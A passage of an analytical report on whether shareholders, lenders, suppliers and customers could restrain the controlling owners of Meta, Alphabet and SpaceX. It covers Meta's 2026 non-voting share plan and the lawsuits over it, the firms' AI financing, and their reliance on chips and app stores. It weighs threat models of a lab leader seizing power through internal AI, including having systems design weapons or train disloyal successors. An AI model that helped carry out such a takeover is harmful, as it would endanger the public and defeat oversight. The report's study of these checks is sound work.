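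Some investors hold their shares through a broker and don't say how to vote, and the broker can't vote for them on a proposal like this one. If we count those 212,856,564 votes and the abstentions as opposition, support falls to about three quarters of the Class A shares at the meeting. The proposal would still win by a wide margin at a company with one vote per share.

The same calculation for other proposals at the meeting gives a less flattering picture of outside investors as a restraint on an AI lab.

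| Proposal | Support among all votes for and against | Support without Class B votes |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27% | 87% |
| One vote per share | 26% | 85% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |

Both AI proposals would have failed even if Zuckerberg had owned no shares. They asked only for a report and an assessment, and Meta's board replied that its existing practices already covered the use of data for AI. Shareholders who accepted that answer might still object strongly to something worse, but Meta's outside investors clearly cared more about pay and voting rights than about these two proposals.

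Outside shareholders couldn't choose the directors either. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, kept his board seat even though, by the same calculation, about 56% of the votes outside Class B were withheld from him.

### Meta's plan for shares without votes

Late in 2025 Meta's managers and directors concluded that their AI plans would need much more outside money. Forecasts that the board saw in May 2026 put the need at hundreds of billions of dollars over several years (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). Theories of dependence suggest that outside investors should gain power over a company in this position. Meta responded by designing a share that would bring in their money without giving them any votes.

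Selling Class A shares would have diluted Zuckerberg's votes. Paying employees in shares also dilutes them, and for years Meta had offset this by buying shares back from investors. The buybacks helped raise his share of the votes from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%, as Gerut reported, but Meta had stopped them for four quarters while it spent heavily on data centres.

Zuckerberg was in little danger of losing his majority. According to Gerut, Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling Class A shares before he fell below half of the votes. A rough check gives a similar figure. He held 3.41 billion votes, or 60.6% of about 5.63 billion, so Meta could have added about 1.2 billion one-vote shares. At $625 each, the price in Meta's $25 billion sale of Class A shares in late October (Meta 2026), they would have raised about $745 billion. But Zuckerberg told the directors that he would not support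 a significant share sale that reduced his voting power. He wanted to keep more than a bare majority, although he evidently tolerated the October sale, which would reduce his share of the votes by about half a percentage point.

The board appointed a special committee of three directors to negotiate for the other shareholders, because Zuckerberg had interests of his own. Its members were Robert Kimmitt, a former ambassador, Charles Songhurst, a technology investor who used to work at Microsoft, and Tony Xu, the chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash. Xu disclosed that he was a friend of Zuckerberg's and said this would not affect his judgement. Rijo reported that the committee met 33 times over eight months.

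These directors had some power. In Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, the board must approve a change to the charter, the company's founding document, before shareholders vote on it. Mint's statement that Zuckerberg's votes allowed him to decide the matter himself is therefore true only of the shareholder vote. Zuckerberg and the board could each block the new shares. He could have replaced directors who refused, but he would then have had to defend in court a deal approved by directors chosen for that purpose.

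In July Zuckerberg gave a second reason for wanting non-voting shares. Californians were due to vote in November on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. According to The Straits Times' *Meta offers Zuckerberg new shares to keep him in California*, he warned Kimmitt that he might have to sell Class B shares to pay the tax, which could leave him with less than 53% of the votes. Within weeks his lawyer wrote to the committee, saying Zuckerberg was considering leaving the state.

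In August Zuckerberg asked for a pay package and 20 non-voting shares for every existing share. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) takes this account from a shareholders' complaint, which draws on Meta's own filing. The voting shares would then have made up only one twenty-first of the company's value. If Zuckerberg had been free to sell all his new shares, he could have kept 60.6% of the votes while owning about 0.6% of Meta. The committee called the request "excessive" and offered a smaller distribution, payable only if the tax passed and just large enough to cover what he would owe.

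The committee also wanted a sunset clause, a charter rule that ends special voting rights after a set time or event. Under its proposal, Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares would have become one-vote shares if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake. CNA reported that he would not support the proposal.

His refusal is good evidence of how much he values control, but the clause would have done little to prevent a power grab. A healthy founder who stayed in office and kept most of his shares would not have triggered it. The clause would mainly have stopped his heirs from inheriting the extra votes, and stopped him from keeping them after he left or sold most of his stake.

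By early September the talks were close to collapse. The three directors discussed what they could do if Zuckerberg would not give way, including "resignation from the board", according to Mint. He then told a larger group of directors over dinner that he would put his Palo Alto home up for sale in four days. The talks moved faster after that, and the deal was mostly done by mid-September.

If the three directors had resigned together, they would have alarmed investors and probably helped anyone who later sued. But they would also have given up their power to block the charter change, and Zuckerberg's votes would have decided who replaced them.

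### What the directors obtained

Under the final terms, every shareholder would receive one non-voting Class C share for each share they held. Zuckerberg would receive about 342 million, and Meta's October *Form 8-K* (2026) set out special limits on his selling them. He could sell 20% freely. The other 80% would be "stapled" to his voting shares, so for each one he sold, he would also have to sell a voting share or convert a ten-vote share into a one-vote share.

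This restriction is serious at first. If Zuckerberg sold all his stapled shares at once and met the condition by converting, about 274 million of his Class B shares would lose nine votes each, and his share of the votes would fall from 60.6% to about 30%.

But the restriction weakens with time. For each quarter he works full-time as a senior executive or executive chair, 2.5% of the Class C shares he originally received become free to sell. After 32 such quarters, or eight years, none would remain stapled. If nothing else had changed, he could then sell every Class C share and still have 60.6% of the votes while owning 6.7% of the company. He could receive more Class C shares if Meta's share price reached targets the company calls extraordinary.

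In return, Zuckerberg promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years, with some exceptions. The committee had cut his request from 20 new shares to one and limited how fast he could sell, but it did not reduce his control. Each sale without a matching loss of votes would also leave him with less to lose, because a fall in Meta's value would not affect the money he had already made from selling. In the earlier formula, *q* × *a* × *L*, his economic share *a* would halve over eight years, which would weaken the deterrent.

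On 20 October, companies that hold Zuckerberg's shares approved the plan by signing a written consent with 56.1% of the votes. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice to other shareholders, confirmed that the plan required no further shareholder approval and that those shareholders did not need to do anything.

Investors who object to having no vote could still refuse to buy Class C shares or offer less for them. A low price would make Meta's data centres more expensive to fund, but it would not let those investors remove anyone.

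### The lawsuits

The first suit that Dina described reached the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, on 27 October. Two union funds and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and the other directors on behalf of Class A shareholders. They alleged that he had "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave California. They called the threat to leave empty because the tax would apply to anyone who had lived there on 1 January 2026, even if they later moved away. They also alleged that the committee's members were not independent of him, and noted that Xu had given at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax.

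On 4 November the court agreed to hold a hearing in early January on whether to block the plan temporarily (Rutz, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*, 2026). Meta had wanted a full trial before the charter change took effect on 19 January. Two weeks later, Meta promised not to issue any Class C shares before or during the trial, which starts on 19 April 2027. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* (2026) reported that the promise also delayed a planned $60 billion share sale. The court has combined ten lawsuits into one, and the lead plaintiffs include CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, and the Danish pension company PFA (Fakti.bg, *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*, 2026).

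The charter change can still take effect in January, but Zuckerberg would have no Class C shares to sell. *Meta legt neue Aktienstruktur auf Eis* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that Californians rejected the wealth tax in early November, so one of his original reasons for wanting the shares is gone. Meta still needs capital, and says it will defend the plan in court.

In 2017, after investors sued, Meta (then called Facebook) dropped a similar plan by Zuckerberg for non-voting shares. It did so shortly before he was due to testify, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*.

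Google's founders were more successful in creating non-voting shares, though a lawsuit delayed the plan and made it more expensive. The company announced the shares in April 2012, and investors sued in Delaware. Under a settlement that the court approved in October 2013, Google agreed to compensate holders of the new shares if those shares traded more than 1% below the voting shares in their first year. It distributed them in April 2014 and owed $522 million the following year, according to CNA.

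These cases are the best evidence in the ownership records that outsiders can restrain a controlling owner. By going to court, investors who could not outvote the owner got Facebook to drop one plan and Meta to suspend another. A court's orders bind an owner however many votes he has. Shareholders in a private company can also sue, so this check does not depend on the lab needing their money.

Delaware's courts protect shareholders as investors, though, which limits what shareholders can do about danger to the public. James McRitchie, a corporate governance campaigner, sued Meta's directors for pursuing the company's profits despite harm to society and to shareholders' investments in other companies. Judge Travis Laster dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, according to ABC News' *Judge dismisses Meta shareholder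 lawsuit claiming that directors' obligations extend beyond company*. A power grab would put the company's value at risk, so shareholders could probably find grounds to sue over it. But they would have to know about it first, and someone planning to seize power secretly would give no notice. By contrast, Meta announced its share plan three months before the charter change was due to take effect, and the investors needed about three weeks of that time to get it suspended.

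### How directors might behave in an emergency

The account of Meta's negotiations comes mostly from Meta itself, so it needs some caution. The company knew that investors had sued over its 2017 plan, and the outcome of the 2027 trial will depend on whether the board acted independently. The committee therefore had a strong incentive to record its resistance in detail, just as the plaintiffs have one to play it down. Both may be partly right, since the directors argued over money for months but left the founder's voting power unchanged.

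Special committees are also examining a possible merger between SpaceX and Tesla, the electric car company that Musk runs. Both boards formed committees of independent directors at shareholders' request, Musk said, and he cannot take part in their discussions because of his conflicts of interest. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype* reported that the committees had not agreed terms and that any deal would need the approval of both companies' shareholders. At SpaceX, Musk's own votes could provide that approval unless the terms required a separate vote by the other shareholders. The committees could still reject a merger or hold out for better terms, but they have no general role in supervising what Musk does with the lab.

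Founders have influence that a count of votes doesn't measure. A founder kept out of a meeting can still influence the directors in it, who may admire him, owe him their seats or expect to do business with him again. Staff may follow a founder's request without asking whether he had authority to make it, and Page or Brin could telephone a researcher at Google DeepMind without going through Pichai.

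Directors might be more willing to resist the owner in an emergency than they were over a share plan, because helping an owner overthrow a government could send them to prison. That is a much stronger reason to resist than a bad deal for investors. But they might know less than they did about the share plan, since they learn about a company's AI systems largely from its managers. Even a board that uses its legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not prevail, as Sam Altman's return to OpenAI showed.

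In an emergency, Meta's board and Zuckerberg could both claim authority over the company. The board could dismiss him as chief executive, and he could then use his votes to replace the directors, perhaps by a written consent like the one his holding companies signed in October. Until a court decided who was in charge, the people running Meta's data centres would have to choose whose instructions to follow.

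## Company accounts for 2026: how far each group pays for its own AI

An owner who cannot be outvoted may still need outside money, but until early 2026 it was reasonable to think that Google DeepMind's owners did not. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* described Google as a parent company that "prints cash" and noted that debt paid for a smaller share of its AI build-out than at the other large cloud companies. Demis Hassabis told Axios that his lab felt no immediate pressure to rush decisions about making money, for example from advertisements. Axios concluded that, "for now", he was the only head of a major lab who didn't have to worry about costs.

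Meta looked financially secure too. Its advertising business was so profitable that for years it had little need to borrow, according to Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising*. xAI had always relied on investors' money, but the merger with SpaceX gave it a parent company with revenue from millions of Starlink subscribers.

By autumn 2026 all three groups were spending more on data centres, chips and other equipment than their businesses brought in, and each had turned to investors for tens of billions of dollars. If Jensen was right that companies must face outside scrutiny again when they run short of cash, that scrutiny should have appeared that year.

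### Spending overtakes income

Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, turned negative in the second quarter for the first time since the company listed in 2004, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet raises US$25 billion from sought-after bond sale*. The shortfall grew in the third quarter. Capital expenditure was $51.4 billion and free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), so operations must have brought in about $42.3 billion. Analysts expect the shortfalls to continue until the quarter ending in September 2027, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported.

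Alphabet (2026) reported in its second-quarter filing that its cash from operations rose from $63.9 billion in the first half of 2025 to $84.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while its capital expenditure doubled from $39.6 billion to $80.6 billion. In July the company forecast capital expenditure of up to $205 billion for the full year. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend another $73 billion in the last three months to reach that figure.

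Meta still had a small surplus in the second quarter, with free cash flow of $784 million (Meta, 2026). In the third quarter, it generated $32.8 billion of cash from operations but had $34.9 billion of capital expenditure, leaving a shortfall of $2.1 billion (Meta, 2026). This was its first shortfall in more than a decade, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). The amount is trivial for a company of Meta's size, but its plans are more telling. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and it has now warned investors that it will need money, as a forecast seen by its board in May had shown.

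SpaceX has much less income to draw on. AI took $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Fakti.bg (2026) reported that the division that includes Starlink made an operating profit of $2.4 billion that quarter. That profit could have paid for only about a seventh of the AI spending.

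The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated how much of each company's second-quarter capital expenditure its operations covered. The table uses his percentages for Alphabet and SpaceX. Meta's percentage comes from its own results and is slightly lower than his 106%.

| Group | Capital expenditure, second quarter of 2026 | Cash from operations | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $44.9 billion | about $39 billion | 87% |
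| Meta | $31.1 billion | $31.9 billion | 103% |
| SpaceX | $18.4 billion | about $2 billion | 12% |

In the third quarter the share fell to 82% at Alphabet and 94% at Meta.

These percentages give a rough idea of what would have happened if investors had refused to provide new money and the companies had left their savings alone. Alphabet would have had to cut its third-quarter spending by 18%, Meta its third-quarter spending by 6%, and SpaceX its second-quarter spending by 88%. After such a cut, Alphabet could still have spent $42 billion in three months, more than it spent in the first half of 2025.

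### How long the savings would last

The companies could also draw on their savings. Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, enough to cover a shortfall like the third quarter's every quarter for more than six years. If Alphabet spent $73 billion in the fourth quarter and its operations brought in no more than before, the shortfall that quarter would be about $31 billion. At that rate, the savings would last about two years. Some of the savings are shares in other companies, which might be worth less by the time Alphabet had to sell them.

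Meta had $82.5 billion in savings at the end of September. It needs hundreds of billions, and nobody outside the company knows how that will be spread over time. If it needed $200 billion spread evenly over four years, its savings would last about 20 months.

SpaceX had about $100 billion in August, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Much of it presumably came from the investors who bought its shares in June. The total had fallen to roughly $90 billion by the end of September, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026).

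Reports differ on how fast SpaceX will spend the rest. CNA reported that the company expected capital expenditure to stay near the third quarter's $19.6 billion, but Fakti.bg reported that its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, expected $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. SpaceX's adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $8.8 billion in the third quarter, which probably overstates the cash its operations produce. With that much cash coming in each quarter, $90 billion would last about two years at the lower rate of spending and nine or ten months at the higher one.

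Musk is the hardest of the owners to outvote, but he also has the greatest need for outside money. Johnsen played down that need in November, saying that deals to supply computing often paid for themselves in under a year and that "a large portion will be just funded by the business itself", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX To Self-Fund Majority Of Compute Expansion, CFO Says*. He may be right, because the AI division's revenue, most of it from renting out computers, rose more than ninefold in a year. But his plan still relies partly on outside money, in the form of customers' deposits, better terms from suppliers and existing debt facilities.

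### What a new shareholder gets

Investors who buy a company's new shares get a claim on its future profits and perhaps a vote. Press reports put Alphabet's share sales in the first half of 2026 at nearly $85 billion, but its filing shows that it had received about $49.5 billion by the end of June. Of that, $20.5 billion came from ordinary shares sold to the public and $10 billion from ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment company. The other $19 billion came from preferred shares, which pay a 6.25% dividend and later convert into ordinary shares.

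The larger figure evidently includes a programme under which Alphabet may sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually at the market price. Alphabet had sold none by the end of June, and planned to use the proceeds mainly to pay taxes on shares it gives employees. It raised $12.4 billion this way in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable.

The June sale also indicates how much investors will pay for a vote at Alphabet. The company sold equal numbers of voting Class A and non-voting Class C shares. It charged the public $355.20 for Class A and $351.80 for Class C, so the vote added about 1% to the price. Such a small premium makes sense when two founders already hold a majority of the votes, though other factors can affect the gap.

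Even a very large investor in Alphabet gets only a small share of the votes. Alphabet's dividend payments imply that it has about 5.9 billion Class A shares and 840 million Class B shares with ten votes each, for a total of a little over 14 billion votes. Berkshire's $10 billion investment bought 14 million votes, about 0.1% of the total.

Meta's plan would give investors still less say. In October it announced sales of up to $97.5 billion of shares, made up of $25 billion of ordinary voting shares, about $12.5 billion of preferred shares and up to $60 billion to be sold over time. The sales over time depend on the non-voting Class C shares now before the Delaware court.

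Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supply chips and other equipment for Meta's data centres, were interested in buying up to $5 billion of the voting shares between them. Reuters noted concern about circular financing, since suppliers would be helping to finance their own customer. Owning the shares would also make the suppliers less willing to act against Meta, because a chip company that cut Meta off would damage its own investment as well as lose a customer. However, a few billion dollars is small compared with what Meta spends on equipment.

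Shareholders can also sell, as they did in 2026. Alphabet's shares fell by about a tenth in after-hours trading when it reported its third-quarter results. Meta's fell about 6% the day after it reported its own results, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Set To Record Worst Day In Nearly Three Months*. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August SpaceX's shares had fallen by roughly half from their peak, which they reached days after the June listing.

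None of this made the companies announce lower spending. Semafor's *SpaceX shares sink after execs promise more spending* reported that SpaceX's shares dropped 8% after its first results as a listed company, largely because of its AI spending, and that its executives told investors to expect the same or more. SpaceX spent more in the next quarter, and Meta raised the lower end of its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion. Nothing either company has published suggests that it would have spent even more if its share price had held up, though that is possible.

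### What a lender gets

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower pays interest, repays the loan on a fixed date and may also agree to covenants, which are promises about how it will behave until then. A covenant might limit further borrowing or forbid the company to pledge its buildings as collateral to another lender. Lenders could in theory ask for a covenant on safety tests or on who may use a lab's most capable models.

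Lenders seem to have asked Alphabet for very little. The company issued $51.8 billion of bonds in six currencies in the first half of 2026, all unsecured, meaning that no particular asset backs them. The note on debt in its filing covers interest, early repayment and the order in which lenders would be paid, but mentions no covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to its lenders. The full bond contracts may contain some, but large companies with strong credit rarely have to promise much, and the usual covenants protect repayment.

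Investors who have bought a bond can sell it but usually cannot demand early repayment. One of Alphabet's sterling bonds does not fall due until 2126. Bondholders could go to court if Alphabet missed an interest payment, but it is very unlikely to miss one. Its interest bill in the second quarter was about $1.6 billion, or 4% of the cash from its operations.

Lenders have more power before they buy, because they can demand a higher rate or refuse. They came closest to using it in July 2026. By early that month, AI companies had sold $270 billion of bonds, almost double the 2025 total. Alphabet's higher spending forecast then set off a sell-off. Lenders to a Meta data-centre project in Texas wanted about half a percentage point more than a similar Meta project in Louisiana was paying. Neha Khoda, a credit strategist at Bank of America, told the newspaper that the market expected the building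 to continue, "just at a higher price point".

Alphabet's bond sale of 6 August gives an idea of how much higher. It raised $25 billion. Before the sale, bankers offered investors up to 0.4 percentage points more than Alphabet's existing bonds were paying, according to Outlook Business (2026). The extra interest is therefore at most

0.004 × $25 billion = $100 million a year.

Alphabet planned capital expenditure of up to $205 billion in 2026, or about $560 million a day. The premium would cost it less than five hours' spending each year. Even if all the bonds lasted 40 years, as some do, the premium would total $4 billion, or 2% of one year's capital expenditure. The true cost is probably lower, since investors accepted a smaller premium on the longest bonds than the bankers first suggested.

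Lenders would have had to charge about eight percentage points more on this bond for the extra interest to reach even 1% of the year's capital expenditure. They would hardly lend at all to a company they distrusted that much. Higher interest rates are therefore a weak restraint on Alphabet, and lenders could slow it noticeably only by refusing to lend.

In August, investors placed orders for about $115 billion of Alphabet's bonds at the peak, more than four times what the company wanted to sell, so they were nowhere near refusing to lend. Alphabet made one concession, telling investors through its banks that it planned to sell bonds in the United States only twice a year. That limits when it borrows there but leaves it free to borrow in other countries.

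### What a data-centre financier gets

Companies can also lease computing capacity. Someone else pays for the building or the chips, which keeps the debt off the company's own accounts. Meta's El Paso project in Texas works this way. Funds managed by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt*. A company linked to BlackRock sold about $12.5 billion of bonds to pay for its part. Meta will pay rent for 20 years from 2028, and the rent will repay the bondholders.

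Owning the building gives BlackRock's funds less power over Meta than Grossman and Hart's theory might suggest. Under that theory, the owner would hold every right that the lease leaves out. But Meta is the developer, the only tenant and the operator, so its own staff will run the machines. Unlike a cloud company, the funds could not switch the machines off without first proving a breach of the lease and then evicting Meta.

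The bondholders would also have little reason to try to restrain Meta, because they depend on its rent. Evicting Meta would end that income unless another company wanted a one-gigawatt data centre at the same price. Meta faces a steep penalty if it abandons the lease, which protects the bondholders' income, but the reported terms include nothing about how Meta uses its AI.

SpaceX has made a similar arrangement for chips. An affiliate of Apollo, a private investment firm, will buy Nvidia chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX for five years, starting in the first half of 2027. Principal payments will total about $40 billion. According to Financial Express' *Meta's $95 billion AI bet*, SpaceX said the deal helps it avoid depending on a single source of funding. Apollo's affiliate will own the hardware and could presumably reclaim it if SpaceX stopped paying. Before it buys the chips, it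 could also cause SpaceX serious trouble by backing out, if the contract allows it.

### What a refusal could slow down

The argument that outside money matters rests on how much the companies have promised to buy. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's third-quarter filing, plus $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started. Meta has commitments of about $825 billion. Alphabet expects to complete most of its long-term supply contracts by 2030. At the third quarter's rate, its operations would bring in roughly $700 billion by then, after salaries and other running costs. Its income may well grow, and it can draw on savings, but neither company seems able to carry out its plans comfortably without investors.

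If an owner needed several times today's computing power to seize a country, a general refusal to lend could delay the attempt by years. It would delay Musk most, because he is furthest from funding his own AI. But investors would have to refuse before the data centres were built, when there might be nothing suspicious to see.

If investors refused to give Alphabet new money, it would not affect the machines already running. In June the company had servers, data centres and related equipment in service that had cost $247 billion. It had another $123 billion of assets not yet in use, mostly equipment it was still installing and buildings under construction, and investors could make these harder to complete. For now, Alphabet could replace what wears out without borrowing. Its depreciation, an accounting estimate of how much value its property and equipment lose with age, was $13.6 billion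 in the first half of the year, and its operations produced six times that amount in cash. Depreciation will rise as the new data centres open.

Investors' complaints in 2026 also largely fit Jensen's theory. Fund managers and analysts worried about too many bonds, falling cash flow and uncertain returns, and showed little interest in conduct.

Public officials, by contrast, have made Meta pay heavily for its conduct. In August it announced an agreement to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle litigation by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, and it recorded $9.89 billion of this as a cost in the third quarter. By comparison, the extra half a percentage point on the El Paso bonds comes to about $63 million a year.

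A shortage of money might even strengthen the integrated groups by hurting smaller companies first. In October Musk warned that more than 200 smaller firms supplying computing power to AI companies could be in trouble, because lenders had become wary of businesses with little revenue outside AI data centres. Musk competes with these firms because he also rents out computers, but lenders have good reason to prefer a borrower with another source of income.

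Alphabet could gain directly from such failures. By the end of September it had given $98.5 billion in guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, almost double the amount in June. If a tenant at a guaranteed data centre defaults, Alphabet has to cover certain payments, but it may also take over the lease and use the site itself. If investors lost confidence in AI, Alphabet could end up with more data centres, and independent labs could have fewer companies to rent from.

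## Contracts and markets: chips, data centres, users and customers

However much money an AI lab has, it needs suppliers willing to sell it chips and electricity. Alphabet has enough savings to cover years of shortfalls, but it depends on other companies' factories to make its chips. SpaceX is much shorter of cash, yet two of its biggest rivals pay to use its data centres. A group's accounts are therefore a poor guide to which outsiders could refuse it something it needs.

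The table shows, for each of six needs, whether each group supplies itself, relies on many outsiders or relies on only a few. The deterrent argument is most promising where a group relies on only a few outsiders, since one or two refusals could be enough.

| Need | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Mostly its own, with help from Broadcom | Few: mainly Nvidia and AMD, plus a chip programme of its own | Few: mainly Nvidia |
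| Chip manufacture | Few: mainly TSMC | Few: mainly TSMC, through chip suppliers | Few: mainly TSMC, through Nvidia; own factory planned |
| Data centres | Mostly its own; rents some capacity from SpaceX | Its own and long leases; rents some capacity from cloud companies | Mostly its own; rents some capacity from cloud companies |
| Electricity | Many suppliers overall, few at any one site | Many suppliers overall, few at any one site | Relies heavily on gas turbines; buys the gas |
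| Distribution to users | Its own search engine, browser and phone system; needs Apple on iPhones and Microsoft on most PCs | Its own apps, mostly on Apple's and Google's phone systems | X and Starlink; needs Apple and Google for phone apps |
| Paying customers | Many advertisers; some very large cloud customers | Many advertisers | Few for AI; many for Starlink |

### The chip suppliers

Alphabet has used its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), since 2015. Broadcom helps develop them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Alphabet can therefore do most of its AI work without Nvidia, whose chips most other labs rely on. But it depends on TSMC, which also makes the main AI chips of Nvidia and AMD.

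Alphabet is easier for TSMC to single out because it designs its own chips. If TSMC stopped making TPUs, Alphabet and the companies that rent TPUs from it, including Anthropic, would lose that supply. TSMC would find it harder to cut off SpaceX, which uses chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, because Nvidia decides who gets them.

Meta buys most of its AI chips. Its own chip programme began with chips for choosing which posts and advertisements to show people, a lighter task than training a large model. In 2025 it also agreed to rent computing from CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and reportedly from Google. By November it was reportedly also discussing using Google's TPU chips. Each new source reduces Meta's dependence on Nvidia, but a deal with Google makes it partly dependent on a direct competitor in advertising and AI.

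SpaceX has the loosest arrangement with its suppliers. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, it told investors that it had no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers. It bought all its graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells to AI labs, through individual purchase orders. It warned that suppliers might put other customers first, raise prices at short notice or demand large payments in advance. Nvidia could therefore turn down SpaceX's next order without breaking a long-term contract. The later deal, in which an Apollo affiliate will buy chips and lease them to SpaceX, still depends on Nvidia selling them.

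Nvidia would have reasons not to refuse. In mid-2025, three customers provided about 53% of its quarterly data-centre revenue, paying $9.5 billion, $6.6 billion and $5.7 billion, according to TechRadar's *The world’s biggest AI chip supplier faces massive risk*. Nvidia did not name them. Industry observers guessed that xAI and Meta were among them, though they could also have been server makers buying for several labs. A supplier that gets so much of its income from so few buyers will be slow to conclude that one of them is dangerous. But chips have been scarce enough for Nvidia to find other buyers, so it would lose less by refusing.

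Musk plans to reduce this dependence with Terafab, a project to make chips with Intel and Tesla. Its long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to draw one terawatt of power, about a thousand times the capacity of SpaceX's two main data-centre complexes in mid-2026. At that point, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework, neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay in the project, and SpaceX expected to keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from others.

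### Why a supplier's refusal takes time to hurt

Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so it could not turn off those it had already sold. It could still withhold spare parts and software updates, which would cause problems gradually.

Suppose a lab has 500,000 chips and plans to double the number every year. If all its suppliers stop selling to it today, it keeps the chips it has, apart from the few that break. After a year it has about half the chips it planned to have, and after two years about a quarter, though better software may let them do more. Such a refusal could defeat a leader whose attempt depended on the larger number, but would come too late to stop one who already had enough.

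Suppliers may also have little time between selling the chips and seeing them in use. SpaceX reported that it got the first part of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, running in 122 days by converting an old factory. It reported that the first part of Colossus II, on sites in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi, took 91 days. The company compared these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. A supplier with doubts would need to act before delivery, when the buyer would probably still look like any other company trying to build quickly.

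A power cut would stop a data centre at once, but American utilities generally have a legal duty to serve paying customers, and could hardly disconnect a data centre because they distrusted its owner. SpaceX's gas turbines make it even less dependent on a local utility, but they also make it depend on reasonably priced gas, a supply of more turbines and permission from officials to run them.

### Reaching users

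Alphabet can put its Gemini models in front of billions of people through Google Search, YouTube, Chrome and Android. But Apple controls the operating system on iPhones and Macs, and Microsoft controls it on Windows computers. Meta's apps have more than 3.5 billion daily users, most of whom use them on phones that run Apple's or Google's software.

SpaceX has a smaller audience of its own. About 550 million people used X or Grok each month by the end of March 2026, and about 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. Starlink connects far fewer people, with 13.6 million subscribers by September, according to a Reuters report by Akash Sriram (2026). SpaceX warned investors that Apple or Google could suspend or remove its apps for breaking app-store rules, which could seriously limit their distribution. People could still open X and Grok in a web browser, though many would probably not bother.

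SpaceX has also tried to reach professional programmers. In April 2026 it agreed to supply computing to Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for writing software, and got an option to buy the company at a $60 billion valuation. If SpaceX decided against the purchase, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. SpaceX wanted to train Grok on records of how programmers use the tool. A purchase would also give SpaceX control of a business that had been free to choose among competing labs' models.

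If an app store refused to carry a group's AI app, the group would lose money and some influence over the public. But it could still use the model internally, and the scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* depend mostly on internal use. A chief executive could have AI systems design weapons or train disloyal successors without offering the public an app. Losing the app would hinder a leader trying to win over voters much more.

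### Many small customers

Advertising provides nearly all of Meta's revenue. In 2020 the company said it had more than 10 million advertisers. If they all spent the same amount, 100,000 of them would have to leave together to reduce its revenue by 1%. Some spend much more than others, so fewer departures might be enough, but even a large advertiser leaving alone would barely reduce Meta's revenue.

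An advertiser that left Meta, however, would lose a good way to find customers while its competitors kept advertising. Meta sells advertising space by auction, so each departure also makes the space slightly cheaper for those who stay, and some of them will buy more. Emerson expected weaker parties to need an alliance under these conditions. Advertisers have formed such alliances, but they first had to agree on a complaint, which they could not do about a plan to seize power that was kept secret from them.

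A single large customer doesn't have this problem. Its managers can decide in one meeting to leave, and the seller would notice the lost revenue. It may also have engineers who work with the seller every week and lawyers who can put conditions into the contract. But its size also gives the seller a reason to offer it a discount, and a customer with no other supplier to turn to may accept the discount and keep quiet.

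Alphabet sells advertising to millions of businesses and rents computers to large companies, including Anthropic. If Anthropic left, Alphabet would lose a big computing customer but keep the advertising income that pays for much of Google DeepMind's work.

In the third quarter of 2026, losing one customer of its AI division would have cost SpaceX more than losing all of Starlink's ordinary subscribers. That customer paid SpaceX about $5 billion that quarter. Starlink's ordinary subscribers paid an average of $69 a month, according to Sriram, so even if all 13.6 million had subscribed for the whole quarter, they would have paid about $2.8 billion.

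### SpaceX as landlord to its rivals

SpaceX's quarterly filing calls that customer only "Customer B", but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg it was Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026).

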